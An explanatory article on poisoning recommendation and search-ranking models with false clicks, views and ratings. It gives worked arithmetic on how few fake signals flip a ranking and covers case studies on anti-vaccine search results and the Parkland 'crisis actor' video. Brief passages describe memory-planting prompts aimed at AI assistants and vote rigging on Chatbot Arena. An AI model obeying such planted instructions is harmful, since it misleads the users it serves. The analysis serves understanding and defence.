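# Data poisoning of recommendation and search-ranking models through user feedback

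## How feedback trains a ranking model, and how false feedback changes it

Data poisoning through user feedback means giving an online service false clicks, views, ratings or reports so that its recommendation or search model learns from them and changes what it shows to everyone else. The attack is possible because such a model learns mostly from data that users supply. The staff of a large video site cannot watch every upload and grade it against every possible search, so the site uses earlier visitors' behaviour as the grade.

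The attacker aims to change a relevance model, which scores how well an item suits a query (in a search engine) or a user (in a recommender). These scores determine the order in which items appear. Both kinds of model learn from explicit feedback, which people give on purpose (ratings, likes, reports), and from implicit feedback, which the service records as people use it (clicks, viewing time, purchases). On its help page *How YouTube recommendations work*, YouTube lists watch history, search history and subscriptions alongside likes, dislikes, satisfaction surveys and the "Not interested" button, and says its system learns from over 80 billion such signals every day. It also compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. Recommending items to a user based on feedback from users with similar histories is called collaborative filtering, and it is one of the main ways a person's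 clicks affect what strangers see on their homepages.

### From a click to a training label

Before a model can learn from a click, engineers have to turn it into a training example, which records what the service showed, to whom and in what circumstances, with a label for what the person did next. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, does this. One stream of data carries user actions, and another carries features, which are the facts about the user and item that the model received as input. A program pairs the two by a key unique to each request and writes out a training example. The system keeps features on disk so that it can still pair them with an action that comes days later, such as a purchase. Items that people passed over become negative examples, and because these vastly outnumber the positive ones, engineers commonly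 keep only a sample of them.

A ranking model's designers choose how much each label counts, and that choice matters to an attacker. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) reviews the method YouTube published in 2016, which uses logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes. A click on a recommended video is a "yes", a showing without a click is a "no", and each "yes" is weighted by the time the person then spent watching. The odds the model learns are therefore the total watch time divided by the number of showings without a click. When only about one showing in a hundred leads to a click, that ratio is very close to the expected watch time per showing, which is what YouTube wanted to predict.

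In a hypothetical example, a service shows a video 1,000 times, and ten people click and watch for five minutes each. The odds are 50/990, or about 0.05. If an eleventh person then clicks and leaves the video running for an hour, the numerator grows by 60 and the denominator stays the same, so the odds rise to 110/990, or about 0.11. That one session more than doubles the video's apparent value, assuming watch time is uncapped and the model learns only from these showings.

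Newer systems use very different models, but their labels still come from largely the same source, user feedback. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube model, built on Google's Gemini language model, that picks candidate videos from a collection of billions for later stages to rank. It is trained to produce the identifier of the next video from a viewer's history and context, and the correct answer is the video the viewer clicked. A hand-designed reward for each click determines how likely that click is to enter the training sample. The identifiers also partly reflect viewing behaviour, because training makes the codes more similar for videos that people often watch in the same sequence.

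Reports and blocks go through the same process. X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, in which a model predicts how likely a given viewer is to like a post, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author, report it and so on. The post's score is the sum of those probabilities, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and the weights for blocking, muting and reporting are negative. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the code, takes apart a popular misreading of it. The weight on a report is 468 times the weight on a like, so people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. But the weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post; the formula contains no tally of reports already made. A false report subtracts nothing directly. If it has an effect on the ranking model, it does so through training, by raising the chance of a report that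 the model predicts for posts and viewers like these. (Moderation systems outside the formula are another matter.)

The model picks what people see, and their reactions train the next version of the model. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an advertising system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the time from showing an ad to updating the model is typically less than an hour and often about 30 minutes, including a wait for the viewer to react. ByteDance's system sends some of its newly learned parameters to the live service at intervals of minutes. Companies update their models this quickly because people's interests drift and an outdated model predicts less accurately. However, anyone who can click can also add to the training data, and with such fast updates they may see the effect within hours.

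False feedback is usually a tiny share of the training data. The Gemini-based YouTube model trains on roughly 250 million examples a day, and the older model that He and colleagues compare it with trains on several billion. Thirty false clicks scattered at random among that many examples would have almost no effect. But an attacker can aim all thirty at one new video or one rare search, which may have only a few dozen genuine examples.

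### What counts as poisoning

Computer security usually tries to keep outsiders away from a system, but people who build machine-learning datasets often let outsiders contribute, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*. Data poisoning uses this access to change a model's behaviour by putting false or deliberately chosen examples into its training data. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for Microsoft's engineers, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) advise them to ask who can contribute to the data they train on. When a ranking model learns from clicks, more or less anyone can.

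Two other practices produce similar-looking results without touching the training data, and people regularly confuse them with poisoning.

Content manipulation changes an item's text, title or tags so that an unchanged model ranks it higher. Stuffing a web page with popular search terms is an old example that still works on modern models. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) generated passages of random words, pasted a search query three times at the front of each, and added them one at a time to a large collection. BGE-base, a widely used retrieval model, ranked the added passage first in 43.5 per cent of trials and among the top five in 74.6 per cent. GPT-4o, used to judge relevance, almost never mistook these passages for relevant ones. However, it gave a perfect relevance score to 53 per cent of good passages that had one random, unrelated sentence inserted at the start.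 None of these trials changed the models themselves, so restoring the original text would restore the original ranking. A poisoned model, by contrast, keeps misranking items that nobody has manipulated until someone retrains it.

The other practice is planting text for an AI assistant to read or remember. Microsoft calls one form of it "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages, and the link behind the button includes an extra instruction telling the reader's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Despite the name, no ranking model trains on the click. If the instruction works, it changes only what the assistant has stored for the person who clicked.

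*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview of the attacks that Google's anti-abuse teams were seeing, distinguishes two kinds of poisoning. In model skewing, attackers contaminate the training data to shift the boundary that a classifier has learned between good and bad input, as when spammers reported masses of their own spam to Gmail as "not spam". In feedback weaponization, they turn a feedback tool against legitimate people or content, as when users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app. Skewing changes a general rule, so the spammer gains from every later message that the changed rule lets through, while weaponization is aimed at a particular victim.

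Bursztein classifies both as data poisoning, which seems a little too broad. Many one-star ratings can push an app down a list sorted by average rating, but computing an average involves no learned model. Weaponized feedback is also data poisoning only if it goes into a training set, rather than just into a sum or a moderator's queue, and outsiders often cannot tell where it goes.

### What an attacker wants, knows and spends

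Most attackers want to change the rank of a particular video, product, page or account, called the target item. A promotion attack is poisoning meant to make the target appear more often, and a demotion attack is poisoning meant to make it appear less often. (Older papers call these "push" and "nuke" attacks.) Some attackers instead want to make recommendations worse for everybody. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, a survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), associates this general damage with rival platforms, and attacks on particular items with individual sellers. General damage also tends to be easy to notice, because the service's own quality measures fall. *Spattack* (2025), a paper on attacks against recommenders that train partly on users' own devices, describes targeted attacks as typically more harmful in practice, since they can bias what people see without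 anyone noticing.

The survey formulates the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the service finds the model settings that best fit all the feedback, genuine and false. In the outer problem, the attacker finds the batch of false feedback that will make this fitting produce the ranking the attacker wants. The attacker never changes the model directly, and the damage occurs when the service correctly trains it on data that includes the false feedback.

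To solve the outer problem exactly, an attacker would have to know the model and the genuine feedback, and much of the research is optimistic about how much an attacker would know. *Spattack* criticizes some published attacks for assuming access to the complete history of user interactions, and others for assuming access to a large part of it. Real services keep those records private. An outsider can train a surrogate, a substitute for the real model, and hope that false feedback that works on the surrogate also works on the real one. Success against a model whose data the experimenter holds is therefore weak evidence about a live service, though it does show that the learning method itself offers no protection.

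An attacker also has to pay for false feedback, which usually comes from fake profiles, invented users whose whole feedback history serves the attack. Many accounts run by one person or group are called Sybil accounts. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses, which grew up largely because services limit how much each account can do. An attacker can save money by making each account do more, but an account that only praises one product is easy to spot. The profiles therefore need plausible activity as padding, which also takes time and money. Wang and colleagues treat knowledge, cost and invisibility as three separate limits on the attacker, though in practice an attacker can often trade one for another.

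### Thirty false preferences: a worked example

A very small model can show how false feedback on one pair of videos changes the order of others. Suppose people search for information about a vaccine, and the service has two videos: one from a hospital, and a testimonial in which somebody tells a personal story. The model is a linear scorer, which multiplies each of a video's features by a learned weight and adds up the results. The two videos differ in only one of the model's features, "is a testimonial", which is 1 for the testimonial and 0 for the hospital video, so only that feature's weight affects which video ranks higher.

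The training data are pairwise preferences. Each record notes that a user, offered both videos, chose one over the other. *BPR* (2012), short for Bayesian Personalized Ranking, set out an influential way of learning from such pairs when all a service has is implicit feedback. Write m for the margin, meaning the hospital video's score minus the testimonial's. The model's predicted probability that a user prefers the hospital video is

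σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)),

the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A margin of zero gives 50 per cent, and a positive margin gives more.

Say that 60 genuine users chose the hospital video and 40 chose the testimonial. Training looks for the margin that makes these choices least surprising, which means minimising the logistic loss

L(m) = −60 ln σ(m) − 40 ln σ(−m).

Setting the slope of L to zero gives σ(m) = 60/100, so the model predicts the share of preferences in its training data. Solving for the margin gives m = ln(60/40) = 0.41, which puts the hospital video on top.

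Now suppose an attacker adds 30 fake preferences for the testimonial. The count becomes 60 against 70, the predicted probability drops to 60/130, or 46 per cent, and the margin becomes ln(60/70) = −0.15, so the testimonial ranks first. The attacker needed only 21 fakes, since 20 produce a tie. The number needed is one more than the hospital video's lead in genuine preferences. With 6,000 genuine choices against 4,000, the attacker would need 2,001 fakes, and on an obscure search with six against four, three would be enough.

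This ballot-stuffing would have flipped a plain vote count just as easily. The model, however, stores the effect of the feedback as a weight on the feature "is a testimonial", which has gone from −0.41 to +0.15. It keeps no record that this testimonial ranked above this hospital video. If two videos about another vaccine differ only in that feature, the model now puts the testimonial first there too, even if nobody has left feedback on either video. The attacker has changed what the model treats as relevant, which affects videos that the attacker never touched and may not know exist.

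The attack moves a hospital video below a testimonial only if the hospital video's lead was already small. Suppose a different hospital video has a further advantage, such as clearer sound, that adds 0.30 to its score. Its margin over a testimonial was 0.41 + 0.30 = 0.71 before the attack and is −0.15 + 0.30 = 0.15 afterwards, so it still ranks higher, though by much less.

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for the better one, uses the same mathematics. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) explains that the site ranks chatbots by Bradley-Terry coefficients, which are scores fitted to pairwise votes with the logistic function above, except that each chatbot has its own score and no features are shared. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) argues that any new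 vote between two chatbots can still affect the rank of a third, because all the scores are fitted together. This helps an attacker, who can also use contests that don't include the target. With over 190 chatbots paired at random, a given one appears in only about 1 per cent of contests. Changing the ranking takes far more votes than in the toy example. For an attacker who rigs only the target's own contests, the paper estimates that moving up a single place takes over 10,000 votes near the bottom of the table and more than 20,000 near the top.

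The toy example leaves out more than scale. It has no position bias, the tendency of people to click whatever is at the top. With position bias, the testimonial would start to collect genuine clicks once the order flipped, and the attack could keep working after the fake feedback stopped. A real model also uses many more signals, any of which might outweigh the effect of the poisoned weight. Real services also discard suspicious feedback before training, and X, for example, removes spam and violent posts after ranking. Filtering the feedback could cut the thirty fakes to five, too few to change the order here. The example also omits the assumption in *BPR* that weights are probably close to zero, which would shrink both margins but leave their signs, and therefore the order, unchanged.

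The toy example also assumes we know which thirty preferences are fake, but the training procedure does not have this information. If thirty more people had sincerely preferred the testimonial, the count would still be 60 against 70 and the margin would be the same −0.15. An investigator with only the finished model could not tell an attack from sincere feedback. Any surviving evidence is in the records of who clicked, from which accounts and when, which are usually held by the company that runs the service.

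## Anti-vaccine videos in answers to medical questions

In 2018 and 2019, people who asked Google, YouTube and Amazon ordinary health questions often got material warning against vaccines. *How AI is already being poisoned against you*, by the security company F-Secure, later attributed the Amazon results to manipulators. There is good evidence that the services showed this material, but much less evidence about why.

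### The searches of 2018 and 2019

The best-known example concerns the vitamin K injection that hospitals give newborn babies to prevent dangerous bleeding. It isn't a vaccine, but anti-vaccine websites often oppose it too. Renée DiResta, who studies online disinformation, described Google's results for "vitamin K shot" in a July 2018 article in *Wired*. According to ECRI's *Top Results, Questionable Advice* (2018), a notice for healthcare providers that summarises her findings, the top result advised parents to skip the injection. The recommendation to have it, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), came fourth, underneath a box of related questions.

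That November, DiResta (2018), in *Of Virality and Viruses*, blamed "thin terms", meaning searches with few results. She also reported that Google's search box suggested "causes autism" after "vaccine", and that YouTube ranked emotional testimonials from parents highly. A writer for Lifehacker Australia repeated the vitamin K search and found Google's results split about evenly between medical advice and arguments against the shot. Microsoft's Bing put better results at the top, but its results as a whole were also a mess.

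BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Is Still Recommending Medical Misinformation, Despite Lawmakers' Concerns* describes three rounds of YouTube searches that a reporter ran in February 2019. The reporter ran each search in a fresh session with no viewing history, then followed the "Up Next" recommendations after the first video. On 14 February, the top result for queries such as "are vaccines safe" and "is it safe to vaccinate my kids" came from a professional medical source a little over two-thirds of the time. The recommendations after those videos mostly led to "Dr. Mike", a celebrity doctor. But sometimes, after a search for "should i vaccinate my kids", they led directly from a children's hospital's video to one of a mother explaining why she had stopped vaccinating.

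Four days later the reporter ran 16 more searches. The first video sometimes came from Johns Hopkins or the Mayo Clinic and sometimes from an anti-vaccine channel, but the follow-up recommendations were always anti-vaccine and ended in a string of videos from VAXXED TV. That channel promotes a film by Andrew Wakefield, whose retracted 1998 paper claimed that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. VAXXED TV did not appear in any of another 25 tests on 19 and 20 February. YouTube mostly recommended Dr. Mike again, along with a debate between supporters and opponents of vaccines from Jubilee, an entertainment channel.

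The sixteen-out-of-sixteen result is closer to one observation than to sixteen, because every run sampled the same recommender on the same day. The tests do show that a good search result did not protect the viewer, since the hospital's video could be at the top of the list and still lead to VAXXED TV two or three recommendations later.

In 2019, journalists at CNN and Axios also reported that Amazon was hosting and recommending anti-vaccine books and films. Two teams of researchers then set out to measure how widespread this was.

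### What later audits measured

An audit of this kind studies a service from the outside. Researchers run automated accounts, record the results and label each item by its stance. Hussein and Eldardiry (2020), in *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces*, ran 13 Amazon accounts for 14 days. Twelve of them browsed chosen items, added them to a wish list or put them in a shopping cart, and then searched; the thirteenth only searched. The researchers collected about 526,000 search results from 29 queries, plus 182,000 homepage recommendations. They scored each page of results from −1 (everything on it opposes vaccine misinformation) to +1 (everything promotes it), giving more weight to higher positions. Neutral queries averaged 0.128, and queries that leaned against vaccines, such as "vaccine illusion", averaged 0.26. An account's history had no detectable effect on its search results,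 but accounts that had interacted with anti-vaccine items saw more of them on the homepage.

In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) collected 36,000 search results without logging in, using 48 queries over 15 days and sorting the results in five ways. Products promoting misinformation made up 10.47 per cent of the results and products debunking it 8.99 per cent, and the misinformation tended to rank higher. In a separate week of tests with logged-in accounts, clicking on an anti-vaccine product led to more misinformation on the homepage than adding the same product to the cart. Hussein and Eldardiry had found no significant difference between those actions.

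YouTube's homepage and recommendations also respond to an account's watch history. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022), accounts watched videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then videos debunking it. For theories about the 11 September attacks, the share of promoting videos among those YouTube showed rose from 14 to 43 per cent after the first phase and fell back after the second.

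In the most reassuring experiment, Margaret Ng, a journalism professor, and her colleagues asked volunteers and paid workers to start from a World Health Organization video about COVID-19 and reach an anti-vaccine video in as few clicks as possible. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study: YouTube did not actively direct users toward anti-vaccine content during COVID-19* reports that the team classified more than 27,000 recommendations, and that the average share of anti-vaccine or hesitant videos stayed below 6 per cent at every step. Real users saw slightly more pro-vaccine content as they went on, while browsers with no history, the kind BuzzFeed News had used, drifted towards irrelevant videos. The experiment took place during the pandemic, after YouTube had changed its system, so it doesn't contradict the 2019 tests.

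For *Vaccine Hesitancy on YouTube*, Mejova and Tizzani (2025) searched YouTube every day from November 2024 to February 2025 for videos about vaccination posted in the previous 24 hours. They kept 3,496 English-language videos that were at least a minute long. Based on a language model's labels of transcript excerpts, 20.8 per cent of the videos opposed vaccination. When the researchers checked again at the end of the period, 96 videos, or 2.7 per cent of the sample, were no longer available. Uploaders had deleted or hidden a third of those. YouTube cited a breach of its rules for only four, all of them anti-vaccine.

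*Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content* (Tizzani and Mejova, 2026) extended the pair's earlier collection to six months and 7,213 videos. The median video strongly against vaccines had 1,065 views and 5.8 likes per 100 views, while the median video strongly in favour had 135 views and 2.0 likes per 100.

Both studies rely on YouTube's search interface for researchers, which is not fully reliable. Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025), in *Forgetful by Design?*, ran eleven queries every week for six months and found that identical searches returned different sets of videos over time. Many videos also disappeared from the results within 20 to 60 days, although they were still on the site. Searching within a day of upload avoids most of the disappearances but not the inconsistency. A more basic limit is that both studies sample what people upload. They show that plenty of anti-vaccine video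 was still arriving on YouTube in 2025, but they don't show where it would appear when a parent searched.

The newest audit of rankings covers breast cancer searches on TikTok rather than vaccines. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) ran 84 queries through 30 new accounts in May 2026 and collected 9,020 results. A small language model judged each video from a single screenshot, so the percentages are rough. Clinical wording, such as "core needle biopsy breast", returned possible misinformation in 6 to 7 per cent of the relevant results, compared with about 54 per cent for wording that sought alternative remedies or expressed distrust of doctors. Searches for other patients' experiences had the lowest rate, under 4 per cent, even though they used everyday language, so everyday language doesn't explain the difference.

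### Three possible explanations

A data void is a search query for which little reliable content exists, so a few motivated producers can fill the results. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, coined the term. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), the researcher danah boyd recalls that in 2016 the two of them watched people deliberately capture search terms that hardly anybody used. Search engines at the time always tried to return something and never showed users a warning that there was too little information. Google's engineers already knew about this problem. Search Engine Roundtable quotes one of them, Matt Cutts, who used to call it the "evil unicorn problem" because there isn't much written about evil unicorns.

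The vitamin K search fits this description fairly well. Doctors regard the injection as routine and few people write in its defence, whereas its opponents write a great deal. The void was not complete, though, because the CDC had a page, which Google ranked fourth. Scarcity explains how blogs could take up half the results, but not why one of them ranked above the CDC. DiResta attributes this to a ranking that rewarded popular sites and sites whose owners knew how to write for search engines. This would not require any false feedback.

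A void is a poor explanation for the other findings. BuzzFeed News easily found videos from major hospitals, and the problem began with the recommendations that followed. Amazon also had good material to choose from, since Hussein and Eldardiry's searches there returned 524 distinct items that opposed vaccine misinformation, 433 neutral ones and 419 that promoted it.

Sincere but lopsided engagement fits those cases better. A parent who believes that a vaccine harmed her child will watch, comment and share, while a parent whose child had an uneventful injection has little reason to watch videos about vaccines. DiResta called this an "asymmetry of passion" in a BuzzFeed News interview. The figures for likes and views on YouTube are consistent with this, and so are Amazon's ratings. Hussein and Eldardiry found that items promoting vaccine misinformation had higher customer ratings than items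 opposing it, and that Amazon's default ranking treated misinformation much as sorting by customer reviews did.

This asymmetry is real, but it is not universal and is less simple than the raw numbers suggest. *Quality, reliability and popularity assessment of Turkish YouTube videos on human papillomavirus* found that only 1.9 per cent of its videos were anti-vaccine. When Tizzani and Mejova adjusted for the size and output of each channel, the odds of a like were only 1.8 per cent higher on a strongly anti-vaccine video than on a neutral one, although the raw like rates differed nearly threefold. They also say that their data cannot show what YouTube's ranking system caused. The sources establish that feedback on these videos is often lopsided. This feedback plausibly produced the rankings, given how such models learn, but that is an inference. It is also an inference that the feedback was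 sincere, since a count of likes doesn't show who gave them.

Coordinated false feedback has the weakest support. DiResta writes that anti-vaccine activists on Twitter organised rings to retweet and follow one another, and ran automated accounts. She gives no data, and her claim concerns Twitter, not Google, YouTube or Amazon. A ring of real people who agree with what they retweet is also a borderline case, because their feedback is organised but not obviously false. The sudden swing in the YouTube tests could have been an attack that somebody cleaned up, but it could equally have been a routine model update or the effect of the new Dr. Mike and Jubilee videos, which had each collected about two million views within a fortnight.

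The audits could not settle the question of poisoning because they were designed to avoid causing any. Juneja and Mitra did not post fake positive reviews, which might have misled real shoppers. Instead, they had their accounts mark existing reviews as helpful, knowing that Amazon wouldn't add those votes to the public count. This was the responsible choice, but it means that their experiment shows how an account's clicks change its own homepage, which is ordinary personalisation. Poisoning requires those clicks to change what other people see. These sources neither establish nor rule out that anyone did this with vaccine content.

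### F-Secure's claim about Amazon

F-Secure nevertheless states as fact that manipulators got Amazon's recommender to show anti-vaccine books alongside medical publications and in medical categories. The claim is part of one sentence in the 2020 article, in which F-Secure also blames manipulation for recommendations of white-supremacist and QAnon material and for helping a 4chan trolling campaign.

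The method F-Secure describes is possible. Amazon recommends items that earlier shoppers viewed or bought together, so an attacker who wants product B to appear beside product A can repeatedly view A and then B, or put both in a basket. The article also notes that fake reviews, ratings and followers are sold cheaply and openly. This shows that somebody could have manipulated the recommendations, but F-Secure offers no suspicious accounts, activity records or test to show that anybody did.

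Ordinary shoppers would produce the same recommendation. Parents who are worried about vaccines may well look at a medical handbook and an anti-vaccine book in one sitting, and a system that counts such pairs will connect the two. According to the article, an investigator trying to tell the difference would need to know every occasion on which somebody viewed or bought the two products together, and to judge whether each of those people was real. The article describes this judgement as "probably extremely difficult". It reports no such check for the vaccine books, so its claim should count as a hypothesis.

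### Why rare searches are cheap to poison

These searches may be vulnerable even though there is no proof that anyone has attacked them. Suppose a video site ranks its answers by the share of viewers who seem satisfied, for instance because they watched to the end. A hospital's video satisfies 12 per cent of its viewers. A campaign group's video on the same question has satisfied 5 of its 100 genuine viewers. If the group adds 10 fake satisfied views, its share rises to 15 in 110, or 13.6 per cent, and its video ranks above the hospital's.

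Ten is more than the group needs. For a video with n genuine views, 5 per cent of them satisfied, the number of fakes x has to meet the condition

(0.05n + x) / (n + x) > 0.12,

which works out as x > 0.07n / 0.88, or about 0.08n. With 100 genuine views, 8 fakes are enough. With 10,000 genuine views, 500 of them satisfied, it takes 796.

Fake views make up about 7.4 per cent of the record in both cases, so a check based only on proportions would not distinguish them. But the attacker has to find accounts for the fake views. One person with a few phones can produce eight, while 796 would probably require buying accounts, and the site would notice a burst of that size much more easily.

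Attacking the hospital's video directly would be harder in this example. If 12 of its 100 viewers were satisfied, the group would have to add 141 fake dissatisfied views to bring its satisfaction rate below 5 per cent.

Small numbers like these are common on YouTube. Half of the strongly anti-vaccine videos in Tizzani and Mejova's sample had 1,065 views or fewer. If a video with 1,065 views satisfied 5 per cent of its viewers, 85 fake viewing sessions that signalled satisfaction would raise that share past 12 per cent, assuming that the site counted them as real. The view counts include all sources, and any single search would account for only some of the views.

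A hundred views are too few to trust this much. One common remedy is to start every video with some imaginary average feedback, so that a few real views can't move its score far. Suppose each video starts with 1,000 imaginary views, 8 per cent of them satisfied, and the hospital's video has so many real views that these hardly affect it. The campaign video then starts with 85 satisfied views out of 1,100 and needs 54 fake ones instead of 8. The same protection also makes a good new video from a clinic wait longer to prove itself.

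An attacker needs about eight fake viewers for every hundred genuine ones whether a search is rare or popular, so targeting rare searches takes roughly the same effort per person reached. A rare search does need fewer fake viewers in total, which makes an attack easier to start. Its small audience may also suit a campaign that wants to reach a specific group, such as parents in the week their baby is born.

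### What the platforms changed

YouTube told BuzzFeed News in February 2019 that over the previous year it had worked to bring up credible news sources in searches on news topics, begun to recommend fewer "borderline" videos that could misinform people, and added panels linking to background information. The panels don't alter rankings, and YouTube recommended some VAXXED TV videos that already carried a panel explaining what the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does.

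YouTube later banned, on 29 September 2021, claims that approved vaccines are dangerous and cause chronic health effects, along with false claims about their ingredients or their effect on transmission. It still allowed discussion of vaccine policy and of past successes and failures, according to the advocacy group Media Matters, and it closed the channels of several prominent campaigners. A week after the ban, First Draft, an organisation that tracked misinformation, still found problematic videos among the most-viewed results for vaccine searches (*Vaccine misinfo stays on YouTube despite wider ban*).

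YouTube has since loosened part of this. It folded its separate COVID-19 rules into a general policy on medical misinformation. This happened in 2023 according to Tizzani and Mejova, and in 2024 according to FOX 29's *YouTube reversing bans on creators flagged for COVID and election misinformation*. In 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, said it would let creators return if YouTube had banned them under its former COVID-19 and election rules.

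Removals also tend to come late. In Tizzani and Mejova's sample, the videos that disappeared did so a median of 14.4 days after upload, while a strongly anti-vaccine video typically had 90 per cent of its views by day 18. By then most of the feedback is already in the training data, and deleting the video doesn't undo what a model has learned from its viewers.

Giving extra weight to authoritative sources works faster. Suppose the site in the example trusts hospitals and so multiplies the hospital's score by 1.5, raising it from 12 per cent to 18. The campaign video, at 13.6 per cent with its 10 fakes, drops to second place. The attacker can still win, but now needs 16 fakes instead of 8. A larger multiplier would raise that number further. The boost depends on who published the video, so the attacker can't gain it through clicks.

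The ten false records are still there, however, so the poisoned order will return at once if the company withdraws the boost. Suppose an independent midwife has made a careful video that also satisfies 12 per cent of viewers. She isn't on the list of trusted sources, so her video gets no boost and stays below the campaign's. If the model has learned from the fakes that testimonials satisfy people, as in the earlier example of thirty false preferences, it will also favour testimonials on other questions where no trusted source has posted anything. It may do the same in recommendations, if the boost applies only to search. YouTube may have had a similar gap. 1Cademy's *Vaccine Misinformation Network Exposure Study Results*, a second-hand summary of a study, reports that YouTube had raised pro-vaccine videos in its search rankings but was still likely to recommend more anti-vaccine videos to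 people who arrived at an anti-vaccine video from another site.

F-Secure explains that to repair the model itself, a company has to go back to a version from before the attack and retrain it on all the data since then, except the false entries. That requires the same difficult judgement about which accounts are real, and F-Secure concludes that companies leave poisoned models as they are. Genuine feedback eventually dilutes the fake feedback. In the example, 26 more real viewers, satisfied at the old rate of 5 per cent, would bring the campaign video back under 12 per cent. If two people a week make that search, this takes about three months.

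## The Parkland survivor video at the top of YouTube's Trending list

On 21 February 2018, a video claiming that a school shooting survivor was an actor reached first place on Trending, YouTube's public list of popular videos. Reporters documented that morning closely and YouTube gave a reason for its mistake, but it remains unclear how much of the video's popularity came from an organised push.

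### An old news report with a new description

A week earlier, a gunman had killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. David Hogg, a 17-year-old student who survived, went on television to argue for gun control. Conspiracy theorists called him a "crisis actor". The term originally meant someone paid to play a victim in an emergency drill, but they use it to claim that a shooting was a hoax.

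The footage in the video was genuine. In August 2017, a CBS station in Los Angeles reported on a quarrel between a lifeguard and one of Hogg's friends on a California beach. Hogg, who was there for the summer, filmed the quarrel and gave the station an interview. On 20 February, an account named "mike m." uploaded a copy of the report with the description "DAVID HOGG THE ACTOR....". Trending showed visitors this description beside the thumbnail and title, according to The Washington Post's *For A Moment, YouTube's Top-Trending Video Was Promoting A Florida Shooting Conspiracy* (2018). Some news stories mistakenly call the description the title.

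Vice's *The #1 Trending Video on YouTube Right Now* first reported the video in second place, with 174,000 views, and was later updated to say it had reached first. BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Blamed Its "System"* notes that a HuffPost reporter pointed the video out at 9:43 a.m. Eastern time. The exact time of removal is uncertain. Splinter's *YouTube Removes Video Claiming School Shooting Survivor Is a 'Crisis Actor'* puts it between 10:30 and 11 a.m., after Splinter had asked YouTube for comment, while Time says only that the video was gone by noon. By then it had more than 200,000 views, collected in about 12 hours according to Neavling's *Growing Fla. School Shooting Conspiracy Catapults YouTube Video to No.1*.

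YouTube removed the video for breaking its rules on harassment and bullying. Schroeder's *Parkland shooting conspiracy video topped YouTube's Trending page* reports that the top three results for "David Hogg" that morning came from an Alex Jones channel and two other conspiracy channels. A search for "Parkland shooting" returned CNN and CBS. After the removal, The Washington Post still found several videos attacking Hogg near the top of the results for his name, including one that promised his "Dirty Secret".

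Later that week, Quartz found that most results for Hogg's name were news reports debunking the theory. But the search box still suggested "David Hogg actor" and "David Hogg crisis actor", because many people were typing those phrases. YouTube also took down an Infowars video claiming that Hogg couldn't remember his lines, but Fortune (2018) reported that people had reposted it several times and an affiliated channel still had a version with the same title.

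### Why YouTube's system misjudged the clip

YouTube said its system misclassified the video because it "contained footage from an authoritative news source". News reports at the time said Trending used a video's view count, how fast that count was growing, and the video's age. VICE News also reported that the algorithm treated authoritative sources differently from obscure ones.

The company did not explain the error further. The system may have recognised the CBS footage and raised the copy's rank, or it may have exempted the copy from a check that would have kept it off the list. Some such check was supposed to exist, since The Next Web's *YouTube still hasn't fixed its Trending problem* (2018) notes that YouTube's description of Trending already ruled out misleading and sensational videos.

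Either way, the uploader seems to have benefited from CBS's reputation, though it wasn't CBS. Bloomberg's *YouTube Promoted Video Fueling Parkland Shooting Conspiracy* notes that the account was not a verified news channel. A boost based on whose footage appears in a video is weak protection because anyone can copy a news clip. The authority boost in the vaccine example depended instead on who published the video.

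A later version of YouTube's help page for Trending also lists as signals where the views come from, including other websites, and how a video performs compared with recent uploads from the same channel. If YouTube already used that comparison in 2018, it would have helped this video a great deal, since the account had fewer than 1,000 followers. According to the page, everybody in a country saw the same list, which YouTube refreshed about every 15 minutes. A video at the top was therefore shown even to people whose own viewing was unrelated to it.

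The clip's 174,000 views were a modest total for a video in second place in the United States, so total views probably did not put it there. Its rank makes sense only if YouTube gave a lot of weight to how quickly a video gained views and how recent it was. In *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)*, Goncalves and Ng found that videos across 104 countries had a median of 437,571 views when they first appeared on the list. The comparison is loose because their data cover later years and a different mix of countries.

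### False metadata and false feedback

Two things about this video could be called a wrong label, and they involve different kinds of manipulation.

The description was false metadata, and adding it was an unusual form of content manipulation because it may have worked mainly on people. Keyword stuffing exploits the way a model matches text, whereas this description gave viewers a reason to care about an old report on a beach quarrel, and their clicks then raised its rank. Litman-Navarro observes in *YouTube Says David Hogg "Crisis Actor" Video Should Never Have Been Trending* that the description, not the footage, broke the rules. CBS's original stayed on YouTube.

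The video's views were feedback to a ranking system, which treats each view as a label of interest. Most of these labels are correct in the ordinary sense, because somebody did want to see the video. A view from a fake account is a false label because no interested person is behind it. A view from someone appalled by the video is harder to classify, because the interest is real but becomes misleading if the system treats it as a sign that the video deserves a wider audience.

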